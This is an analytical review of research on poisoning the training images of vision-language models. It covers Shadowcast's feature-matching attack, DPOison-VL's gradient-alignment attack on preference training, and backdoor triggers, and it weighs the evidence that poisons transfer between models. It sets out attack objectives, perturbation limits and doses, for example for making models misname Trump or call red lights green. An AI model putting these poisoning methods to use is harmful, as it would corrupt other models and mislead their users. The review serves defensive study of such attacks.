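# Transfer of Poisoned Training Images Between Vision-Language Models

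## How training images are poisoned and what it means for a poison to transfer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph and ask who the person is, or what a warning light on a dashboard means. Developers train these models on images paired with text, much of it gathered from the web and from datasets compiled by others. Anyone who can slip examples into this material can try to influence the resulting model, an attack called data poisoning. In a common example from research on vision-language models, a model answers "Joe Biden" when a user uploads an ordinary photograph of Donald Trump, after training on a small number of doctored pictures.

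To poison an image this way, the attacker usually needs a model to compute the changes on, called the source model. The model that later trains on the image, called the victim model, may be a different one, with different components and built by a different laboratory. A poisoned image transfers if it was computed on the source model but still works on the victim model.

Showing an altered image to a trained model can change its answer to that image but does not change the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack. Training on an altered image does change the model, so it later gives wrong answers about unaltered photographs from users who have no part in the attack.

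### The parts of a vision-language model

A typical vision-language model has three parts that run in sequence, described here in the notation of *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on the training of such models. The vision encoder $E_v$ turns an image $I$ into a list of numbers called features, $v = E_v(I)$. The connector $P_\phi$ converts the features into the format that the language model uses for words, $z = P_\phi(v)$. The language model $f_\theta$ takes $z$ and the user's text and produces the answer piece by piece. The subscripts $\phi$ and $\theta$ stand for parameters, the numbers inside each part that training adjusts.

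The encoder turns each picture into a grid of feature vectors. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, uses a set-up of the LLaVA model in which each vector holds 1,024 numbers, and the connector turns it into 4,096 numbers to fit the language model. Everything the language model gets from the picture passes through these vectors, so if two photographs have nearly the same features, the rest of the model has almost no information to tell them apart, even if they look different to a person.

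The relevant kind of training also comes from LLaVA. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined an existing vision encoder to an existing language model in two stages. They first trained only the connector, at that time a single matrix, on 595,000 images with captions. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples that each paired an image with an instruction and an answer. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, meaning that its parameters never changed. Freezing the encoder leaves much less to train. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *InstructBLIP* that it helped cut the number of trainable parameters in their fine-tuning from 1.2 billion to 188 million. The practice has lasted, and the LLaVA experiments in *OnceSelect* still keep the encoder frozen, but *BackdoorVLM* notes that developers may also choose to train it.

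Four models recur in poisoning research, and they differ in both encoder and connector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced LLaVA's single matrix with a two-layer network and moved to a higher-resolution version of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, a separate network that uses a fixed set of learned queries to extract a fixed number of vectors from the encoder's output. Its Q-Former also takes in the user's instruction, so the same photograph can reach the language model in different forms depending on the question. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reused the encoder and Q-Former of an earlier model, BLIP-2, and trained only one linear layer on top. Its successor, *MiniGPT-v2* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), dropped the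 Q-Former and joined every four neighbouring vectors into one.

| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L, 336-pixel images | Two-layer network (MLP) | Liu and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | ViT-g/14 from the EVA family | Q-Former, then a linear layer | Dai and colleagues |
| MiniGPT-4 | ViT-G/14 from EVA-CLIP | BLIP-2's Q-Former, then a linear layer | Zhu and colleagues |
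| MiniGPT-v2 | EVA, 448-pixel images | Four neighbouring vectors joined, then a linear layer | Chen and colleagues |

The models' names are a poor guide to which components they share. MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 have similar names but different connectors. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 come from separate groups, but both use BLIP-2's encoder and keep it frozen. Of the four models, only LLaVA-1.5 uses an encoder from outside the EVA family.

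### One photograph of Biden

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known form of the attack on visual instruction tuning. In its example, the attacker wants the model to name Joe Biden when users show it a photograph of Donald Trump. Trump is called the original concept and Biden the destination concept. The attacker takes a real photograph of Biden, with a caption that correctly names him, and changes the pixels very slightly until the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a photograph of Trump. A person who checks the result still sees Biden and a true caption, so researchers call this a clean-label attack. A dirty-label attack would use a false caption, which a reviewer could catch by comparing it with the picture.

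The doctored pair then goes into the training data. The frozen encoder turns the picture into Trump-like features, while the target text is about Joe Biden. Training adjusts the language model, and often the connector too, to produce that text from those features. When a user uploads a genuine photograph of Trump, the encoder produces similar features and the model answers "Joe Biden".

Each doctored photograph imitates a single photograph of Trump, but the attacker wants the model to make the error on new photographs. Xu and colleagues therefore collected 200 pictures for each concept, paired them at random, and tested on a separate set of 200. They report strong effects from as few as 50 poisoned examples.

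The underlying technique predates vision-language models. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used it on image classifiers in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* and called it a feature collision. They froze all but the last layer of a network and trained that layer to separate dogs from fish. To make the network misclassify a particular fish, they altered one picture of a dog until its features matched those of the fish, then added it to the training data with the correct label "dog". A single poisoned picture succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. This result somewhat overstates the method's reliability, because the layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it was certain to fit every example, including the poison. The researchers warn against expecting 100% success in general.

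Shafahi and colleagues also tested the attack with every layer trainable. When the feature extractor was frozen, the boundary between "dog" and "fish" had rotated by 23 degrees on average to put the poisoned picture on the dog side, which put the target fish there too. With all layers trainable, the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poisoned picture's features matched those of other dogs. This made the attack much harder, and the best success rate was about 60%, with about 50 poisoned pictures per target. Similarly, if the encoder is trainable, training can fit the Biden photograph to its caption by restoring its Biden-like features, without changing how the model treats Trump. A frozen encoder rules this out, so the usual practice of freezing the encoder when training vision-language models helps the attacker.

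### The feature-matching objective

Xu and colleagues write the alteration as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x_d$ is the clean photograph of the destination concept, Biden, and $x_o$ is a photograph of the original concept, Trump. The attacker can vary only the poisoned image, $x_p$. $F$ is the source model's vision encoder, so $F(x_p)$ and $F(x_o)$ are the features of the poisoned image and the Trump photograph. The attacker minimizes the straight-line distance between these features, which is written as double bars with a subscript 2.

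The condition on the right keeps the picture looking like Biden. The bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single colour value in any pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the most that the attacker allows. Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, so no value moves by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Shafahi and colleagues had mostly used a softer constraint, a penalty that grows as the picture changes more from the original, but they got the same result on the dog-and-fish task with a hard limit of only 2 steps.

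This formula doesn't include the language model, the connector, the caption or the user's question. If the victim has the same frozen encoder as the source and prepares its images in the same way, the poisoned photograph has the same Trump-like features in both, even if their language models differ. The attacker can replace the language model with a larger one from another company without recomputing the image.

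If the victim uses a different encoder, $F'$, training depends on $\|F'(x_p) - F'(x_o)\|_2$, but the attacker has only made $\|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2$ small. The first question of transfer is therefore whether $F'$ also places the doctored Biden photograph near Trump. Comparing $F(x_p)$ with $F'(x_p)$ directly can't answer this, because different networks produce features of different length and scale, as *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out for image classifiers. A sensible test is whether $F'$ places the poisoned picture closer to Trump than it places the untouched Biden photograph.

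If the altered picture is no closer to Trump under $F'$, the attack fails, and the victim model trains on what is effectively a correctly captioned photograph of Biden, which is slightly helpful. Transfer can also be partial. An alteration that moves the picture part of the way towards Trump under $F'$ may still have some effect, and an attacker can try to make up for weaker poisons by adding more of them. Closeness alone is not enough, since the victim model still has to learn to link Trump's features with the word "Biden", and it has only a limited number of poisoned examples to learn from.

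An attacker can also compute a poison from the source model's training updates instead of by feature matching. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) attacks preference training, in which each example holds an image, a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The attacker works out the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move for it to prefer the wrong name for a photograph of Trump, then alters the training images until an ordinary training step on them moves the parameters in nearly that direction. This calculation uses the probabilities that the model gives to whole answers, so the poison depends on the source's language model as well as its encoder. It therefore probably needs the source and victim to be more alike than a feature-matching poison does, though this is a guess from the method and not yet a finding.

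### What the attacker knows

Security researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the victim system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker has little or none. A grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between, and may, for example, know how the victim represents its inputs as features.

Xu and colleagues use the terms "grey-box" and "black-box" more narrowly. In their grey-box setting, the attacker has access only to the victim's vision encoder, which is all the feature-matching objective requires. This access is often realistic because many models use encoders that anyone can download, as LLaVA-1.5 does with CLIP. In their black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the victim and must compute the poison on some other open model. The attacker in *CBV* (2026) also knows nothing about the victim's design, parameters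 or training, and can only publish a poisoned dataset and wait for someone to use it.

"Black-box" describes the attacker's knowledge, so a black-box attack can still involve two similar models. Suppose an attacker computes poisons on MiniGPT-4 without knowing that the victim is InstructBLIP. This is a black-box attack by Xu and colleagues' definition, but both models use BLIP-2's frozen encoder, so their features match about as well as they would for a grey-box attacker. Success would not be evidence that poisons can transfer between different encoders. The black-box experiments in *Shadowcast* are a harder test because they transfer poisons from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, which use EVA-family encoders, to LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder.

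### Poisons that need no source model

Many attacks on training data involve no such computation. In the crudest, the attacker adds an image with a false caption to the dataset, such as a photograph of Trump captioned "Joe Biden". The attacker doesn't have to fool an encoder, and any model that can recognize Trump's face can learn the wrong name for it, but the false caption isn't concealed.

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a subtler mismatch between text and image. Each poisoned example pairs an image with a question that does not fit it, such as a question about something red when the object in the picture is white, and an answer chosen by the attacker. The mismatch becomes the trigger, so the trained model gives the attacker's answer when text and image disagree and behaves normally when they agree.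 The attacker uses a vision-language model to check that the mismatch is real, but needs no access to the victim's encoder. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on average across four models.

A fixed visible trigger works on the same principle. The attacker adds one pattern to some of the training images, gives them all the chosen answer, and later adds the pattern to any image that should set off the behaviour. *BackdoorVLM* compares such triggers on LLaVA-1.5 and a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, with about 1% of the training data poisoned. A pattern blended into the image made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer in 97.3% of attempts and Qwen2.5-VL in 64.3%. It made them append the attacker's text to an otherwise normal answer in 93.5% and 29.9% of attempts, respectively. Another image trigger, from a method called BadNets, almost never made either model refuse.

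The same table lists *Shadowcast* at 0.0% on LLaVA-1.5, which is hard to reconcile with what Xu and colleagues found on that model. The benchmark is built around triggers and may be poorly suited to *Shadowcast*, which uses none, so that one number deserves little weight.

These attacks show that a poison can work well on one model and badly on another even when the attacker tailored it to neither. Models differ in how readily they learn an association from a few examples, which affects every kind of poison. A blended pattern is in the pixels and a false caption is in the text, so both are present whichever encoder processes the image. But when a photograph of Biden is doctored so that a model encodes it as Trump, the resemblance to Trump exists only in the features of the source model's encoder, and perhaps in those of other encoders that respond to the same tiny changes.

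## The case for transfer in the Shadowcast experiments

Xu and colleagues were the first to test whether a second model's encoder responds to those changes. Claims in later papers that *Shadowcast* works across architectures are based on this experiment.

### Tasks, training and scoring

Xu and colleagues divide the four tasks into label attacks and persuasion attacks. The two label attacks teach the victim model to misidentify what an image shows, so that it identifies Donald Trump as Joe Biden or a check-engine light as a low-fuel light. The two persuasion attacks teach it misleading claims, that a hamburger and fries make a healthy meal or that playing video games is good for children's physical health.

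The researchers collected the pictures from Google's image search and sorted them by hand. LLaVA-1.5 wrote a caption for each picture of the destination concept, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrote the caption to stress the attacker's point. For example, a picture of a bowl of vegetables got a caption praising their fibre and vitamins.

The clean training data were 3,500 images with detailed descriptions, previously used to tune MiniGPT-4. The researchers added 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 150 or 200 poisoned samples to this set. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of both victim models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and fine-tuned them with LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

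After training, each model answered a plain question, such as "Who is this person?", about each of the 200 test photographs. In the label tasks, the attack succeeds if the reply names the destination concept and doesn't name the original one. Under this strict rule, an attack fails if the poisoned model no longer recognizes Trump and answers "a man in a suit", so the score could miss damage from a partly transferred poison. In the persuasion tasks, no single phrase marks success, so GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply agreed with the attacker's story. Human raters checked 270 replies per task and agreed with GPT-3.5 on 99% of them.

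With access to LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, the attacker needed 30 poisons, under 1% of the data, to succeed more than 60% of the time on both label tasks. Beyond 50 poisons, the success rate passed 95% for Trump to Biden and 80% for the engine light. Attacks on MiniGPT-v2 succeeded more than 50% of the time with about 50 poisons made on its own encoder. A developer would struggle to notice these attacks from benchmark scores. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 56.28 after clean training and between 56.15 and 56.41 after training with the Trump poisons.

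The training set is small, though. The original LLaVA learned from about 45 times as many instruction examples, and an attacker poisoning the same 1.4% share would need more than 2,200 poisons instead of 50. Xu and colleagues kept the clean data at 3,500 pairs throughout, so their results don't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisons or on their share of the training data.

### Three directions of transfer

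The black-box tests on LLaVA-1.5 use poisons crafted with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. An appendix also tests poisons crafted with LLaVA-1.5 on MiniGPT-v2. InstructBLIP is never the victim. The original MiniGPT-4 is neither source nor victim, but the paper sometimes spells MiniGPT-v2 as "MiniGPT4-v2", which can be confused with it.

| Source model | Victim model | Encoder families | What Xu and colleagues report |
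|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, same encoder | Over 95% (Trump) and 80% (engine light) beyond 50 poisons |
| MiniGPT-v2 | MiniGPT-v2 | EVA, same encoder | Over 50% with about 50 poisons |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | EVA to CLIP | Weaker, but rises with the dose in all four tasks |
| MiniGPT-v2 | LLaVA-1.5 | EVA to CLIP | Weaker, but rises with the dose in three of four tasks |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-v2 | CLIP to EVA | Weaker, but still effective in general |

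The paper plots the transfer results as curves and gives no percentages for them in its text. For both victim models, it reports that the attack is less effective when the source is a different model but "generally remains potent". It never defines that phrase, which could describe anything from a mild nuisance to a serious threat.

Still, Xu and colleagues have a good case. Their three models differ in encoder, connector and language model, so a shared component can't explain the transfer. The attack transferred in both directions between LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, so it is unlikely that one of them is unusually easy to poison. Of the eight curves for LLaVA-1.5 (four tasks, two sources), seven rise consistently with the number of poisoned images, a pattern that a few chance replies would not produce. An attacker also doesn't need a 95% success rate. Someone who wants to spread a falsehood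 about a politician may be content with a model that repeats it in half of its answers, and can add more poisoned images if the first batch is too weak.

### Pixels or captions

If the attack's success rate rises with the number of poisoned examples, the examples are changing the model, but the change could come from their captions rather than their altered pixels. The captions in the Trump task name Joe Biden, sometimes as the current president in a suit and tie. In a training set of 3,500 pairs, 200 such captions might lead the model to overuse the name and apply it to any man in a suit at a podium. More captions would strengthen this tendency, so the success rate would rise even if the victim's encoder extracted no Trump-like features from the doctored photographs.

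Adding the same photographs of Biden with the same captions, but with the pixels unaltered, would test whether the captions alone cause the effect. Xu and colleagues instead compare their poisoned models with one trained only on the clean pairs. The missing control matters little for the grey-box results, since 30 ordinary captioned photographs are unlikely to make a model misname Trump most of the time. The transferred effect is weaker, so it is easier to confuse with a side effect of the captions.

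Only one curve failed to rise, the one for the junk-food task with MiniGPT-v2 as the source. The InstructBLIP poisons for this task had the same goal and praised healthy food in the same way, and with them the attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 did rise. If the captions alone explained the effect, both curves should have risen. The difference suggests that the altered pixels matter, at least for this task. This comparison is an accidental control, and the other three tasks have none.

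Xu and colleagues don't explain the exception. Transfer is possible on this task, because the poisons from InstructBLIP worked on it. One plausible cause is that the researchers randomly resized and cropped images while computing the InstructBLIP poisons, to match that model's training, but not while computing the MiniGPT-v2 poisons, because MiniGPT-v2 doesn't use such augmentation in fine-tuning. Changes that survive random resizing and cropping depend less on the exact grid of pixels that one encoder reads, so they may transfer better to another encoder. Image size could also matter, since MiniGPT-v2 reads larger pictures than LLaVA-1.5. If either guess is right, the failure has more to do with image preparation than with any deep difference between the encoders. Remaking the MiniGPT-v2 poisons with random cropping would settle much of the question.

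It is also unclear how complete the failure was. The paper's opening figure shows LLaVA-1.5 describing a hamburger and fries as healthy. According to the caption, the poisons came from MiniGPT-v2, the combination that did badly. If the caption is right, at least some replies flipped. But the appendix prints an almost identical reply, which also mentions tomatoes and cucumbers, from a model whose poisons came from LLaVA-1.5. Two differently poisoned models may have answered nearly alike, or one of the captions may give the wrong source. Either way, the figure is weak evidence that poisons from MiniGPT-v2 worked on LLaVA-1.5.

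### The video-game task

After training on clean data alone, LLaVA-1.5 already called video games good for physical health on about half of the test images in the video-game task. A 50% success rate on this task therefore means the poison had no effect.

A fairer measure asks how many of the remaining images the poison turned. If $s$ is the reported success rate and $b$ is the rate for the clean model, that share is

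$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

provided that the poison never turns one of the attacker's answers back into a correct one. With $b$ at 0.5, a reported 75% shrinks to 50%, and a reported 60% shrinks to 20%. For Trump to Biden the correction should be close to nothing, because a clean LLaVA-1.5 has little reason to call Trump Biden.

Xu and colleagues take a more favourable view of the 50%. They think it indicates that the attack can move a model on a subject where it started out neutral. That is a real risk, since people who want to shape opinion would probably target such subjects. But a neutral model is the worst kind for testing transfer, because up to 200 captions that praise football and outdoor play as good for children's health could shift its answers towards "yes" even if the pixels had no effect.

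The same problem affects the result for MiniGPT-v2 with its own poisons. Xu and colleagues count anything over 50% as a significant impact on all four tasks, but on the video-game task that figure means little without the clean model's starting point. It is safest to leave this task out of the count. Of the six remaining transfer curves for LLaVA-1.5, five rise with the dose, and four of those five come from the two label tasks.

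### How many independent tests?

Xu and colleagues stress that their models "differ in their vision encoders", which is true of every pairing they tested. But the two source models they used against LLaVA-1.5 have similar encoders, both from the EVA family. If one of these encoders shares a weakness with LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, the other very likely does too.

The two source models therefore provide less evidence than two independent tests would. They have different connectors and language models, but feature matching uses neither. The main experiments test transfer from EVA to CLIP and the appendix tests transfer from CLIP to EVA, so all the transfer evidence in the paper concerns one pair of encoder families. The two families are also related, despite their different names, because EVA's developers trained it to reproduce CLIP's features. The experiments don't test any encoder that has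 no link to CLIP.

The paper does not report testing poisons made on InstructBLIP against MiniGPT-v2, although the researchers already had those poisons and a working procedure for poisoning MiniGPT-v2. This test would have provided much more evidence about whether transfer depends on the similarity of the encoders. If it does, InstructBLIP's poisons should work nearly as well on MiniGPT-v2 as MiniGPT-v2's own poisons do, and better than they work on LLaVA-1.5. If they worked no better on MiniGPT-v2 than on LLaVA-1.5, the encoder explanation would be doubtful.

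Shadowcast explains the transfer in one sentence, as likely due to "adversarial transferability in vision models", and cites papers from 2016 and 2017 on attacks against finished models. Those papers describe how an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another trained separately. This is a reasonable guess, but any wrong label may be enough to fool a classifier. Here the doctored photograph of Biden has to move towards Trump in particular, and far enough for the victim model to learn something about Trump from it.

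This part of the explanation would be cheap to test, because it needs no training at all. In the notation of the feature-matching objective, with $F'$ for the victim's encoder, one could compute

$$r = \frac{\|F'(x_p) - F'(x_o)\|_2}{\|F'(x_d) - F'(x_o)\|_2}$$

for each of the 200 or so poisons. A value well below 1 means that the alteration brought the picture closer to Trump in the victim's features. If $r$ stayed near 1 while the model still learned to answer "Biden", the captions would become the main suspect. If $r$ fell, and fell furthest for the tasks and sources with the steepest curves, the authors' explanation would look very good. Xu and colleagues report no measurement of this kind, so adversarial transferability is still a hypothesis about their result.

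### Attempts to repeat the result

Xu and colleagues posted *Shadowcast* in February 2024 and revised it that October. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published it in its main track the same year, but referees don't usually rerun experiments. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeats that *Shadowcast* is effective across architectures, in nearly the words of the paper's conclusion. It reports no new test, so the claim rests on the same experiment in both papers.

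*CBV* comes closest to a replication, using *Shadowcast* as a baseline for a rival attack. The task is to make a model write "dog" where a picture shows people, but only when the picture carries a trigger pattern, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Across four victim models, *Shadowcast* succeeded 56–58% of the time in image captioning and 63–66% in question answering. The victims include InstructBLIP, which would fill a gap in the original experiments.

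Comparing the victims weakens the support those numbers seem to give transfer. *CBV*'s own attack uses CLIP as its stand-in for the unknown victim, and the baselines follow most of the same settings. If *Shadowcast* also ran on CLIP, then LLaVA-1.5, which has a CLIP encoder, should have been by far the easiest target. It was barely ahead of the others in captioning and came third of four in question answering. Perhaps the poisons were made with each victim's own encoder, in which case nothing transferred. Or perhaps the text caused most of the effect, since *CBV* classes *Shadowcast* as an attack that needs changed captions and groups it with the dirty-label methods. The changes to the images may also have been larger. *CBV* sets a perturbation of 0.1 for its baselines, and if that is on a colour scale from 0 to 1, it is about three times the 8/255 that Xu and colleagues allowed.

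However, none of the five older clean-label attacks in the same comparison, most of them from image classification, reached 15% on any victim. The *CBV* researchers describe these attacks as making a correctly labelled picture resemble a triggered one in the features of a stand-in model, which is close to what *Shadowcast* does. They conclude that such poisons often carry too little of the detail that a vision-language model needs to write a caption or answer a question. The failures are a reason to doubt that feature matching on a stand-in model works in general. They are weaker evidence than a direct test would provide, because the researchers were promoting a rival method and a trigger attack is a different task from swapping two politicians.

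Three papers report very different scores for *Shadowcast* on LLaVA-1.5: over 95% on the best task in the original paper, between 58% and 64% in *CBV*, and zero in the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark. Neither of the later papers reruns the original tasks, so the differences probably reflect how each team adapted the method at least as much as how well it works.

*DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites *Shadowcast* among its inspirations and uses poisoning to protect privacy. The method alters a person's private photographs so that a model fine-tuned on them fails to learn who the person is. On LLaVA-1.5, protecting every photograph cut the rate at which the model identified people from 94% to about 2%. The equivalent rates for Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2 were 3% and 5%, which the paper presents as "cross-model generalizability". But Miao and colleagues computed the alterations separately for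 each model, so these results don't show whether a photograph altered for one model works against another. This matters because the people the method is meant to protect can't know which model a stranger will train on their pictures.

Jian and Yang report that their poisons for preference training transfer between models. Those poisons don't rely on feature matching, however, so their success would not confirm that feature-matched images transfer from one encoder to another.

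## Poison transfer in newer models and in preference training

After visual instruction tuning, developers often train a model further on preferences, for instance to make it invent fewer details. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer in each example relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. *Shadowcast* did not examine attacks on preference training. Jian and Yang tested them on two newer families of open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and ran the control that Xu and colleagues had omitted.

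### Correct preferences, altered pictures

In the version with politicians, the attacker contributes a photograph of Joe Biden, the question "Who is this person?", a better answer that names Biden and a worse answer that names Donald Trump. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the pair. The attacker changes only the photograph's pixels, by at most 8/255, the same limit Xu and colleagues used. After training, the model should call Trump "Biden" but still name Biden correctly.

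In two further tasks, doctored photographs of blue cars are meant to make the model call red cars blue, and doctored photographs of green traffic lights are meant to make it call red lights green. Jian and Yang took the politicians' photographs from *Shadowcast* and the other pictures from Visual Genome, a public image collection. They generated the answers with the starting model and kept only the unambiguous ones.

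The clean training set had 12,283 preference pairs, so a poison rate of 2% means about 246 added pairs, and 5% means about 614. Because the attacker had fewer than 280 photographs per task to doctor, some appear in several pairs with different wording at the 5% rate.

### Gradient alignment

A pair that correctly prefers "Biden" for a picture of Biden could still damage the model's recognition of Trump because of how training changes the parameters. The gradient for a set of examples is the direction of parameter change that would raise the training loss fastest. Each training step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

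The attacker computes two gradients on the source model. The first, $g_t$, comes from genuine photographs of Trump, and points in the direction that would most strengthen the model's preference for the right name over "Biden". The other, $g_p$, is the gradient of the ordinary DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. Training moves against $g_p$. If $g_p$ points the same way as $g_t$, each step that fits the poisoned pairs also weakens the model's preference for the right name when it sees Trump. The attacker alters the pixels to increase the agreement between the two directions:

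$$\Gamma = \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|_2 \, \|g_p\|_2}$$

The top of the fraction is the inner product of the two gradients, and the bottom divides out their lengths. $\Gamma$ is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Gradient alignment targets only the effect that training on a picture would have on the model, whereas feature matching aims to bring the picture's features close to another's. With gradient alignment, a photograph could therefore in principle have the desired effect without its features coming near Trump's.

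The method is approximate because the attacker aligns the gradients at the model's starting parameters, which change with every training step. Jian and Yang prove a bound on the attack's effect that includes a penalty for this drift, and the penalty grows with the number of steps. The attack persisted in their experiments even though two passes through the data take nearly 400 steps at their settings. When they trained for five passes at a poison rate of 8%, success on the Trump and traffic-light tasks held steady after the second pass, and success on the car task declined moderately.

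As a last step, the attacker ranks the finished poisons by how far each should shift the model's preference and contributes the highest-ranked ones. Ranking helps a little, but most of the effect comes from the altered pixels. On Qwen3-VL-2B, poisons chosen at random from the same pool succeeded 74.2%, 59.5% and 91.8% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 79.8%, 66.5% and 98.0% for the highest-ranked poisons.

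### Transfer from Qwen3-VL-2B

Jian and Yang then trained three other models on the pictures they had altered using Qwen3-VL-2B. The figures in brackets are percentage-point increases over the same model trained on the same pairs with unaltered photographs.

| Model trained on the poisons | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (source model) | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
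| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% (+16.0) | 15.0% (+14.5) | 42.0% (+42.0) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% (+12.0) | 18.5% (+18.5) | 41.0% (+41.0) |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% (+20.0) | 15.5% (+15.5) | 59.0% (+58.5) |

The poisons transferred in all nine cases, but they were much less effective on the victim models than on the source model. On the Trump task, the victims scored between about a sixth and a quarter of the source model's score. The traffic-light poisons kept the most effect, with victims scoring between two-fifths and three-fifths of the source model's score. Calling 41% of red lights green is 57 points below the source model's rate, but it is still a serious failure and would be enough for someone who wanted to cause accidents.

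The comparison with the source model is less reliable than it appears, because Jian and Yang don't state the poison rate in the transfer test. The source model's scores come from rates of 2%, 5% and 2% for the three tasks. Success generally rises with the rate, so if the transfer test used 5% throughout, the true gap on the Trump and traffic-light tasks is wider than the table shows. The source scores are also averages over three runs, whereas the transfer scores are all multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with a single run on the 200 test photographs. With so few photographs, chance can move a score near 16% by about five percentage points either way.

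The victims' resistance to poisoning can't alone explain the loss. When the attacker made the poisons on the victim model, Qwen3-VL-8B was more vulnerable than Qwen3-VL-2B on the car task at the same 5% poisoning rate. Yet poisons made on the 2B model fooled the 8B model on only 15% of red cars.

Some of the loss may come from the text. Jian and Yang stress that preference training works best on answers the trained model would have given itself, so they had each source model write its own. In the transfer test they reused the selected pairs, so the answers presumably came from Qwen3-VL-2B as well. A victim model may learn less from another model's phrasing, regardless of how its encoder represents the image. If so, the table understates how well the altered pixels transfer. Having each victim rewrite the answers but keeping the altered images would show how large this effect is.

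### What the unaltered photographs rule out

As with the captions in *Shadowcast*, the words alone might have caused the effect. Several hundred examples that rank the answer "green" above "red" could teach a model to favour "green" for any traffic light.

The control tests this directly and shows that the words have almost no effect. After training on the unaltered photographs, no victim gave the attacker's answer on more than 0.5% of the test images (one in 200) for any task. This training was still strong enough to change a model's answers. It raised the share of green lights that InternVL3.5-8B recognized from 20.0% to 64.5%, but the model never called a red light green. After training with the altered pictures, it did so 41.0% of the time.

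Random noise within the same limit raised success on the source model to no more than 2.5% on any task, which suggests that the attack depends on how the pixels are changed. Jian and Yang report no random-noise test on the other three models, but there is no obvious reason why noise would be harmless to the source model and harmful to the victims. Although some of the success rates are low, these results are the best evidence so far, better than the *Shadowcast* curves, that computed changes to training images can carry a specific false association from one vision-language model to another.

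The Trump scores for InternVL3.5 are hard to interpret because these models often refuse to name people. After the poisoned training, InternVL3.5-8B gave the name "Biden" for 12.5% of the photographs of Trump, about the same rate as for genuine photographs of Biden (12.0%). Refusals probably limit the score, so the model may confuse the two men far more than 12.5% suggests. Checking this would require knowing how often the model still named Trump correctly, which the paper doesn't report.

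### No advantage within the Qwen family

Poisons made on Qwen3-VL-2B worked better on InternVL3.5-1B than on Qwen3-VL-8B, the larger model from their own family. Averaged over the three tasks, the rise over unaltered photographs was 31.3 points on InternVL3.5-1B, 24.2 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 23.8 on InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B's four-point advantage over InternVL3.5-8B on the Trump task could be due to chance, and refusals may also explain it.

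Differences in general vulnerability don't explain why the expectation failed. Jian and Yang also applied their method directly to each 8-billion-parameter model on the junk-food task from *Shadowcast*. At a 5% rate, they succeeded 98.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B and 73.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. These results suggest that InternVL3.5-8B is harder to poison, yet the transferred poisons worked about as well on it as on Qwen3-VL-8B.

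The table does not support the guess that gradient-alignment poisons need a victim more similar to the source model than feature-matching poisons do. That guess was reasonable because gradient alignment uses more of the source model. The table is weaker evidence about encoders, because the two Qwen models may have different encoders despite their shared family name, and three victims are too few to separate the effects of family, size and encoder. InternVL3.5-1B, the most affected victim, is also the closest to the source model in size.

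Transfer varied more between tasks than between victim models. The traffic light task transferred best to every victim, perhaps because lamp colour is a simple property that most encoders represent similarly, while telling two elderly politicians apart depends on finer detail. But the car task also depends on telling red from another colour, and it transferred no better than the face task. Traffic lights were also the easiest task on the source model, so those poisons may simply have been stronger before transfer.

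### Feature matching fails on its own encoder

Jian and Yang also tried feature matching on Qwen3-VL-2B, using that model's own encoder. This should have been easy because the poison didn't have to transfer between models. At the same poison rates as before, the attack succeeded 12.5% of the time on Trump, 1.8% on red cars and 2.2% on red lights. Xu and colleagues had achieved a success rate above 95% on LLaVA-1.5 with the same collection of political photographs.

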